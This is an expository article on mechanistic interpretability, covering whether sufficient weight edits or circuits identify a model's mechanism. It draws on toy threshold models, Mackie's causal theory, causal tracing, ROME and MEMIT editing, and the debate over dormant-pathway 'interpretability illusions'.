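# Whether a sufficient set of edited weights identifies the mechanism behind a model behaviour

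## Sufficient edits, sufficient circuits and what counts as a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A common experiment is to change a few of the network's internal numbers and see whether a behaviour appears or vanishes, such as recalling a fact or refusing to answer a harmful question. If it does, researchers often conclude that they have found the mechanism of that behaviour. "Mechanism" here means the parts of the unedited model, and the steps they carry out, that produce the behaviour.

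Showing that a change is sufficient to produce a behaviour does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it. A change can produce the behaviour without touching whatever normally produces it, and several quite different changes can each be sufficient. The conclusions an experiment supports depend on what the researcher changed, what they left alone, and which other changes would have worked.

### The parts of a transformer

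Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the final vector determines the scores, or logits, of the possible next tokens.

A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between tokens: a head computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and adds a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current vector *x*. It then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. The fixed vector is the neuron's output column, since it forms one column of the MLP's output matrix. With *aᵢ(x)* for the activation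 of neuron *i* and *cᵢ* for its output column,

MLP(*x*) = *a₁(x)c₁* + *a₂(x)c₂* + … + *aₙ(x)cₙ*.

The weights are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input, while activations differ between inputs. Editing a weight therefore changes the model permanently, whereas changing an activation affects only one run.

Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the output is therefore a sum of contributions (apart from a normalisation step), and that a component can easily raise or lower a logit by a set amount. Because the contributions are summed, one can make up for another.

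### Ablation, patching, steering and rank-one edits

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, with an average over a dataset, or with the value from another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from any state it could really be in. If a model fails after an ablation, the cause may therefore be the unnatural replacement value rather than the missing contribution.

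Activation patching, which some authors call an interchange intervention, copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one MLP's output with the saved value, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The method finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark, so it misses the components that handle those facts.

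Patching can be done in two directions. Denoising copies values from a clean run, where the behaviour occurs, into a corrupted run, where it does not, and shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies values from the corrupted run into the clean run and shows which clean values are necessary for the behaviour.

A steering vector is a fixed direction *v* that a researcher adds to the activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A rank-one edit changes weights instead. It replaces a matrix *W* by *W* + *uv*ᵀ, so that for an input *x* the layer's output becomes

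*Wx* + (*v*·*x*)*u*.

The edit always shifts the output along the direction *u*, by an amount *v*·*x* that depends on the input. A rank-one edit is therefore close to a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. If the matrix is an MLP's output matrix and *v* has just one nonzero entry, the edit changes only one neuron's output column.

### A model with three weights

Suppose a model has three weights, w = (1, 1, 0), and its output is on when w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is at least 1. Removing a weight means setting it to 0. The table compares the results of a few changes in this model and in a second version whose threshold is 2.

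| Change | Weights | Sum | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | on | on |
| Keep only w₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | on | off |
| Keep only w₂ | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | on | off |
| Remove w₁ and w₂ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | off | off |
| Set w₃ to −2 | (1, 1, −2) | 0 | off | off |

A sufficient circuit is a set of components that still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. At threshold 1, {w₁} and {w₂} are both sufficient circuits. They are disjoint, and each is minimal, meaning that no component can be removed without losing sufficiency. A necessary set is a set of components whose removal makes the behaviour fail. The two weights together are necessary, but neither is necessary by itself.

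A sufficient edit, by contrast, is a change to a set of weights that produces or removes a behaviour while all other weights stay as they were. Setting w₃ to −2, or to any other value below −1, is a sufficient edit because it turns the output off. Yet w₃ contributed nothing to the sum, deleting it makes no difference, and it belongs to no minimal sufficient circuit. Editing and deleting can also have different effects on weights that do contribute. Setting w₁ to −1 turns the output off, but deleting w₁ does not. An edit can add a contribution that was never there, whereas ablation only removes an existing one. A researcher who searched for a weight that removes the behaviour and found w₃ would have gained control of the output but learned nothing about what had kept it on.

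At threshold 2, both active weights are necessary and neither is sufficient on its own. The edit to w₃ still works as before, so we cannot even tell from its success whether the model has a spare route.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same contrast with logic gates. If a component C fires when A *and* B do, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore it. If C fires when A *or* B does, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one of them has no effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) identifies the AND pattern with components in series and the OR pattern with components in parallel. Real transformers contain both, including backup heads that provide a form of self-repair by taking over when another head is ablated.

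A component that restores a behaviour under denoising may still depend on other components to produce it. In another toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching in the neuron's clean activation alone restores the answer, because that activation already reflects the head's output. Ablating everything except the neuron would remove the input it needs. To test a whole circuit, they recommend noising every component outside it and checking that the behaviour survives.

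The choice of measure also matters. With an on/off measure at threshold 1, removing w₁ appears to have no effect, but if the sum is measured instead, the same removal lowers it from 2 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda advise continuous measures for exploratory work because a measure with a cut-off can hide a large contributor, or attribute the whole effect to whichever one happened to cross the threshold.

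In logic, if *x* is necessary for *y*, then *y* is sufficient for *x*. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that this rule does not hold for causes, and defines separate probabilities of sufficiency and necessity. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the effect appears when the cause is introduced in cases where both were absent. The probability of necessity is the chance that the effect disappears when the cause is removed in cases where both were present. For w₁ at threshold 1, with w₂ free to be 0 or 1 and w₃ idle, the probability of sufficiency is 1. In the model as given, the probability of necessity is 0.

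### Mackie's account of causes

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone edited a neural network. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) considers experts who say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was an indispensable part of a larger set of conditions that was sufficient for the fire. It was not sufficient by itself, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler. Neither the short-circuit nor the larger set was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire under other conditions.

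Mackie calls this an inus condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. In his formula, *A* is an inus condition of a result when "(*A* and *X*) or *Y*" is necessary and sufficient for it, and neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone. For example, if w₁, w₂ and w₃ are 1, 1 and 2 and the threshold is 2, then w₁ is an inus condition of reaching the threshold, because w₁ and w₂ reach it together but not separately, and w₃ reaches it alone.

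The original example takes the limiting forms of the scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) lists as "C₁ or C₂", where each cause is sufficient, and "C₁ and C₂", where each is necessary. The model has the first form at threshold 1 and the second at threshold 2.

The most useful part of Mackie's 1965 paper for weight editing is a further requirement. Saying that *A* caused a result, he argues, often implies that no separate sufficient condition was present on that occasion. In his example, fire experts check this by tracing the actual course of the fire. At threshold 1, the claim that w₁ turned the output on fails the check because w₂ was also present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory without this requirement, so both weights count as causes on that version.

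Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research systematically overlooks them because its standard test is to change one component and look for a change in the output. Removing either w₁ or w₂ alone leaves the output on, so someone who ran only those two tests would conclude that neither weight matters.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

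Researchers who intervene on a model make claims of four strengths: that an edit controls the behaviour, that the behaviour is located in a particular place, that certain parts are necessary for it, or that they have found its mechanism. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder to match such claims to evidence. The ladder's rungs are association (whether two things occur together), intervention (whether changing one changes the other) and counterfactual (whether the output would have been different for this particular input). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

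To show control, a researcher needs only an intervention and a baseline. If *h* is an activation and *y* the output, the researcher shows that *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) differs from *p*(*y*), where "do" marks a value that the researcher has set. Joshi and colleagues put weight edits on the same rung, with the parameters θ in place of *h*. In their running example, if overwriting a layer's activations makes a model refuse more often, the result supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new ways of attacking the model. Similarly, they say that a steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite is a control handle, but it may mix several concepts, may be one of many that work, and may use a route that the model does not ordinarily use. The edit that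 sets w₃ to −2 is also a control handle of this kind.

A claim of location goes further, because it concerns which part of the model normally produces the behaviour. Reading information out of a layer does not establish this, since a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations) may predict refusal from a layer that has no influence on refusal. Ablating a circuit is better evidence, but Joshi and colleagues class the result as the effect of one chosen ablation and "not yet a unique localisation". For comparison, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends adding families of prompts not used in the search and control interventions that patch unrelated states. At threshold 1, a test that keeps only w₁ shows that w₁ can produce the behaviour, but saying that the behaviour "is located in w₁" wrongly suggests that w₂ does not produce it.

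Researchers disagree somewhat about what establishes necessity. Joshi and colleagues treat it as the counterfactual claim that, for a particular input *x₀*, removing the set *S* would have changed the output. They hold that this requires a structural model of what stays fixed when *S* is removed, and that an average effect over many prompts is not enough. Heimersheim and Nanda call noising a test of necessity, and Joshi and colleagues accept the use of both patching directions as a practical step. There is some justification for the looser practice, because a network is, in Mueller's phrase, a complete causal graph, and a researcher can rerun the identical input with one part missing, which is impossible for a past event such as a house fire. It remains unsettled whether later components should be allowed to react to the removal. If they are, self-repair can make an important part look dispensable,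 but freezing them puts the model in a state that it never enters on its own.

The claim to have found the mechanism is the strongest. Joshi and colleagues read it as saying that exactly one sufficient set exists, up to some stated notion of equivalence. Finding a sufficient set proves only that there is at least one. Further experiments of the same sort will not establish that it is unique unless they rule out the alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports such alternatives in large language models, where circuits that barely overlap each perform the same task faithfully.

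Standard methods for finding circuits do little to expose this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which scores every connection in the network, averages the scores over all examples of a task, and keeps the smallest number of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. The procedure always returns one circuit because it assumes, without checking, that the model handles all the examples in the same way.

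A mechanism also includes steps, and tests on the final output can miss them. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. Its central feature, for "next in the sequence", appeared in a middle layer with nothing leading into it, so the circuit left out how the model computed that feature. Mueller reran the analysis with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer, and found that features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

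*From Approximation to Emergence* sets four conditions for accepting a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. This standard works well in the three-weight model at threshold 1. It rejects {w₁}, because ablating w₁ leaves the behaviour intact, but it does not reject {w₁, w₂}.

The wording of published claims is often stronger than such evidence supports. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. Excluding conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the share to 47%. These figures are rough because language models rated the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. The figures also measure only wording, so the findings themselves may still be right.

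### Three readings of "same mechanism"

Claims of mechanistic identity are either that a set found by intervention is the mechanism, or that two edits or two models work by the same mechanism. The second kind of claim is ambiguous. Suppose each weight in the example multiplies an input feature that is either 0 or 1, and the output is on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is at least 1. The model discussed so far is the case where every feature is 1. We can then compare the circuit that keeps only w₁ with the circuit that keeps only w₂.

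If "same mechanism" means the same parts, the two circuits differ completely. Overlap is easy to count, but it makes sense only if the parts have a common labelling. Two separately trained networks have no common labelling, because reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change a network's behaviour.

If "the same mechanism" means the same algorithm, the two circuits share a mechanism, because each compares one feature with a threshold. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reason to prefer this definition to one based on counting parts. Re-expressing a circuit's variables in another basis, or adding a variable that does nothing, yields a formally different circuit that is just as faithful. The definition's weakness is its dependence on the level of description. Any two circuits with the same outputs run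 the same algorithm if described coarsely enough, while one model may run several algorithms under a finer description. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence of models that run several for a single task.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) compares models' mechanisms by how they respond to changes in the input, without examining their internals. It describes each input by attributes, such as an object's shape and its background, and each intervention changes one attribute. A model is invariant to an intervention if the change does not raise its loss (its average error). The paper calls two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ mechanistically similar when I(θ₁) = I(θ₂), where I(θ) is the set of interventions to which a model with parameters θ is invariant.

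To test this, they trained some image classifiers on pictures with an added small box whose position indicated the correct label, and others on the same pictures without the box. When they moved the box at random, the first group lost much of its accuracy and the second lost none. By this standard the two groups use different mechanisms, and so do the circuits {w₁} and {w₂}, since one responds to x₁ but not x₂ and the other does the reverse. The standard suits questions about how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. It is less suited to questions about editing, because two networks that compute their outputs in quite different ways count as similar if they ignore the same attributes, and because the result depends on which attributes the researcher thought to vary.

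### When there is a single smallest sufficient set

Referring to "the" minimal circuit assumes that there is only one. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that this is true if the family of sufficient sets is closed under intersection, meaning that the members shared by any two sufficient sets also form a sufficient set. The intersection of all the sufficient sets is then itself sufficient, and it is the unique smallest one. With every feature on, the model at threshold 2 meets this condition, because its sufficient sets are {w₁, w₂} and {w₁, w₂, w₃}, which share {w₁, w₂}. At threshold 1 the condition fails, because {w₁} and {w₂} are each sufficient but share nothing, and the empty set leaves the output off.

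That much holds for any finite collection. It is harder to say when closure holds. Simas proves a condition that guarantees it, but for the inputs to a decision, not for weights. A set of inputs is sufficient if any two admissible situations that agree on those inputs call for the same response. Closure is guaranteed if every combination of input values can occur. To prove this, let I and J be sufficient sets, and let situations *s* and *s′* agree on every input that I and J share. A third situation *t* can then take its I-values from *s* and all its other values from *s′*. It agrees with *s* on I and with *s′* on J, so all three call for the same response, and the shared inputs are sufficient.

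The proof fails if *t* cannot occur. Simas gives the case of two inputs that only take the values 00 and 11, with a different response for each. Either input alone determines the response, so there are two disjoint minimal sufficient sets. Similarly, in the three-weight model at threshold 1, keeping only w₁ works as well as keeping only w₂ if x₁ and x₂ always match. Once (0, 1) and (1, 0) can both occur, the circuit {w₁} gives the wrong output for (0, 1) and the circuit {w₂} gives the wrong output for (1, 0), so a sufficient set must contain both weights. Some of the ambiguity between rival circuits may therefore come from a narrow choice of prompts, and a wider choice would remove it.

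The result does not carry over to weights in general. At threshold 2, with inputs limited to 00 and 11, the value of x₁ still determines the correct output. But without w₂ the network never reaches a sum of 2, so {w₁} is not a sufficient circuit even though {x₁} is a sufficient set of inputs. In a transformer, sufficient sets of inputs and sufficient circuits correspond even less closely, because a single weight usually acts on a mixture of many features.

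Whether a set is sufficient can depend on the range of inputs. Simas examined a digit classifier that takes an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but the minimum over all 4¹⁶ possible combinations was fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, a pair of inputs shows why it is needed.

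## Rewriting a stored fact in layers where tracing did not find it

Experiments on factual recall in 2022 and 2023 raised doubts about whether a successful edit reveals a mechanism. They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which are small and dated by 2026 standards, but researchers still argue about what the results mean.

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must get the city from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the source by first searching for the activations that carry the fact, with a method they called causal tracing. They then tried to rewrite the fact by editing the weights that produce those activations.

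### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of denoising. It treats a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in downtown) and an object (Seattle), and runs the model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researcher saves all the activations and notes the probability of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about, so the probability of the right answer falls.
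3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. A large effect means this one state carries enough information about the subject for the model to recover the right answer.

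Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. The earlier site was the new finding, and it seemed to depend on MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

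Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration with the MLPs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The low-layer states therefore matter mainly because the middle MLPs process them.

From these results they proposed a mechanism in which MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject's name and output stored information about it, these outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. If that is true, writing a fact into one of these layers cannot show that the layer held the fact beforehand.

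### The ROME edit

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's output matrix *W* as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations, and the value is *Wk*, the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model output "Paris".

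The key *k₀* is the average activation at the last token of the subject's name, taken over 50 short random texts that end with the name. The value *v₀* comes from an optimisation. With the weights fixed, ROME searches for an MLP output that makes "Paris" as likely as possible, with a penalty if the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" changes. It then inserts the pair with the update

*Ŵ* = *W* + *u*(*C*⁻¹*k₀*)ᵀ, where *u* = (*v₀* − *Wk₀*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k₀*)ᵀ*k₀*).

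This is a rank-one edit, with *C*⁻¹*k₀* in the role of *v*. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k₀* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly *v₀*. The matrix *C* describes how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to existing memories. For example, if *C* were the identity matrix and *k₀* were (1, 0), the key (0, 1) would keep its old value.

The edits worked well when Meng and colleagues tested them on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% on the original prompts,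 but the fine-tuned model preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

They also tried the edit at every combination of layer and token. Edits at the last token of the subject's name worked best, and edits in the middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18. Since tracing had pointed to the same region, they concluded that they understood "not only *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

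That reading was reasonable at the time, because two different methods agreed and an edit that survives rewording looks like a change to the model's knowledge of the subject. But both results were averages over many facts, and nobody had yet checked whether each fact was easiest to edit in the layer where tracing had located it.

A successor, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), edits the same region. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that it can insert up to 10,000 facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes how it spreads each change over several adjacent MLP layers. With five layers to edit, MEMIT makes a fifth of the required change in the first, recomputes what remains, makes a quarter of that in the second, and so on.

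### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison between tracing and editing. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, traced each one, and edited each one separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. When tracing, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time, because restoring a single one has too small an effect to register clearly.

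The rewrite score measures an edit by dividing the rise in the false answer's probability by the largest possible rise. An edit that takes the false answer from 2% to 51% scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model. The tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. ROME still rewrote them, and its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

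Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Much of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, since ROME scored above 96% at every other layer. The 94.7% therefore doesn't mean that one layer is the right place to edit.

If nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. The scores on reworded prompts help to answer this objection. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation, leaving most of it unexplained, yet adding the tracing effect raised the share to just 30.3%.

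Another possible explanation was that inserting a falsehood is the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others, each with four editing methods. The table shows the share of variation in rewrite scores that the layer explains alone and together with the tracing effect, for ROME and for fine-tuning of five adjacent layers.

| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME, layer alone | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning, layer alone | Fine-tuning, with tracing |
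|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Give a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the noised subject produces | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact Forcing | Give the true answer despite a noised subject | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

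Fact Forcing has little practical use, but like tracing, it adds noise to the subject and aims to restore the true answer. It showed the strongest link to tracing, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Knowing where tracing located a fact also did little to help erase it, which is perhaps the most surprising row.

The main result held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a method that localizes facts by setting activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Without this last result, one could argue that facts are spread so widely that every edit hits part of them.

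Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture, but they cite earlier work on reordering a transformer's layers as evidence that the order matters little, whereas Hase and colleagues cite the same work as a reason to find their own hypothesis surprising.

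They accept that causal tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better on average. They think tracing shows where the forward pass carries information about a fact, and that where best to intervene is a separate question. Editing a layer with no tracing effect is then much like setting w₃ to −2 in the three-weight model, because the edit controls the answer without showing what had produced it.

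A layer with a low tracing effect may still take part in recall, because restoring one component may do nothing if it depends on another that is still corrupted, as in the AND gate described by Heimersheim and Nanda. The experiment shows that a successful edit is not enough to infer where a fact is stored, but it does not prove that the edited layers played no part in producing the original answer.

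### A pathway that the model does not normally use

How could an edit succeed in a layer that has nothing to do with the fact? Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offer an explanation based on a narrower kind of activation patching. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, a researcher can replace only its part along one direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from activation *b* into activation *a* gives

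*a* + (*v*·*b* − *v*·*a*)*v*.

The patch can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along *v* and movement along *v* affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that *v* can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The prompts differ along the first direction, but it is causally disconnected, so changing it has no effect downstream. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. Patching along the sum of the two uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

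Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2*h₂* + *h₃*, which equals *x*. (Published versions differ in the sign of the 2, which does not affect the argument.) Only the third value contributes to the output, since the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Part patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
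|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₃* | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| *h₁* | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₂* | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h₁* and *h₂* in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the activations of the two runs differ by 4/√2 along the chosen direction, so the patch adds 2 to both *h₁* and *h₂*. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is also what patching *h₃* would give. But *h₃* has not changed, and no input to this network could produce the hidden values (3, 2, 1).

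Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP's neuron activations that would change one fact's answer to the other's. The patches often worked, but they stopped working once the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, and that therefore cannot affect anything downstream, was removed. Patching the MLP's entire activation also had almost no effect, just as patching *h₁* and *h₂* in full has no effect in the toy network.

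They argue that such directions should be common. An MLP usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Its neurons also pick up much of the information in the stream, whether or not the layer uses it.

A second experiment, on GPT-2 Small, supports this. The model read sentences in which Mary and John are at a store and John gives something away, and it had to name Mary as the recipient. Patching along one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. The team then found a direction in a substitute MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output, which had an even stronger effect. So what the layer had learned could not explain why such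 a direction existed.

A rank-one weight edit, the kind ROME makes, can reproduce the effect of a patch. Patching from *b* into *a* along *v* changes the MLP's output by (*v*·*b* − *v*·*a*)*Wv*. Call this change *c*, and choose any vector *r* with *r*·*a* = 1. The edited matrix *W* + *cr*ᵀ then gives the same output for *a* as the patch did, because *cr*ᵀ*a* = *c*. In the toy network, the hidden value *h₁* had no influence while its weight was 0, but raising that weight to 4 makes the input 1 produce 5.

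An edit applies at every token, whereas the patch applies at only one, so Makelov and colleagues checked whether this mattered in GPT-2 XL and found that it made almost no difference. They offer this as a mechanistic explanation for the findings of Hase and colleagues. The evidence shows that rank-one edits constructed from patches can work through dormant pathways, but not that ROME's own edits usually do.

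### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the effect is probably common but regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over many neurons. They think a real case would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

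Their main technical objection is to the test for an illusion, which removes the part of a direction that has no downstream effect and checks whether the patch still works. They apply it to *h₃* in the toy network, which everyone accepts as the correct answer. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ineffective part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and an effective part (0, 0.4, 0.2). The full patch gives 5, but a patch with only the effective part gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the correct direction also counts as an illusion under this test.

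The result depends on whether the effective part, which is shorter than 1, is rescaled to length 1. Rescaling brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale it, but they expect this to make the gap larger, which the arithmetic contradicts. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't separate the two directions in this example, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, and the test rejects both. The toy network has only one output, and therefore only one effective direction, so it is too small to show whether the test works.

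GPT-2 Small provides better evidence. A direction in its residual stream reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal (a reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed). For the MLP direction, the removal cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The test can therefore distinguish some directions in a real model.

Wu and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as failing to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues respond in their appendix that several components share this computation, so a component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip the answer. For the factual experiment, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only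 return the answer it was trained to return.

That is a good reason not to treat these directions as the model's representation of a fact. It weakens the explanation of ROME less, because ROME also fits its value to one fact at a time. If a search over a single example can easily find a way to produce a chosen answer, that helps explain why ROME works in so many layers.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. That version keeps the word "illusion" but says that patching along directions is not inherently unsuitable for interpretability, and recommends applying it to the residual stream and checking the results by other means. Wu and colleagues still defend the search for distributed representations, provided researchers train on many examples and test on new ones. Whether or not one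 calls the effect an illusion, a pathway that stays dormant on ordinary inputs is not part of the unedited model's mechanism.

### How researchers judge localization now

The question "Where does the model store this fact?" has at least three meanings, which recent work increasingly distinguishes. A fact has representational localization if a probe can read it from a small set of units. It has causal localization if intervening on a small set of units changes whether the model expresses it. It has editable localization if changing the weights in a small region rewrites it without disturbing other facts. Causal tracing provides evidence of causal localization and ROME provides evidence of editable localization, so the success of one does not confirm the other.

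Even a claim of editable localization needs a comparison with edits to other regions, using the same editing method and size of change. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that editing randomly chosen attention heads can work about as well as editing heads selected by a localization method.

The newest direct comparison of tracing and editing had mixed results. Park and Jo studied masked diffusion models, which produce text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They edited the layers four at a time and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because editing still worked in layers far past those where the tracing effect had faded.

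A fault in the tracing method probably does not explain the result for Dream, since two other ways of localizing facts agreed almost perfectly with tracing in that model. The result for LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues. It comes from comparing average curves, as Meng and colleagues did, whereas Hase and colleagues found near-zero correlations in GPT-J using individual facts. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying them out.

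*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up studies confirmed the weak link between tracing and editing in other models, and it uses gradients to choose layers instead. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text. Edits succeeded 94.77% of the time in the last three layers, 95.22% in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.00% in layers chosen separately for each input. The choice mattered more on a finer-grained test of generalisation, where the scores were 70.90, 75.01 and 76.25 respectively. Tracing therefore helped somewhat, although edits to the last three layers succeeded almost as often.

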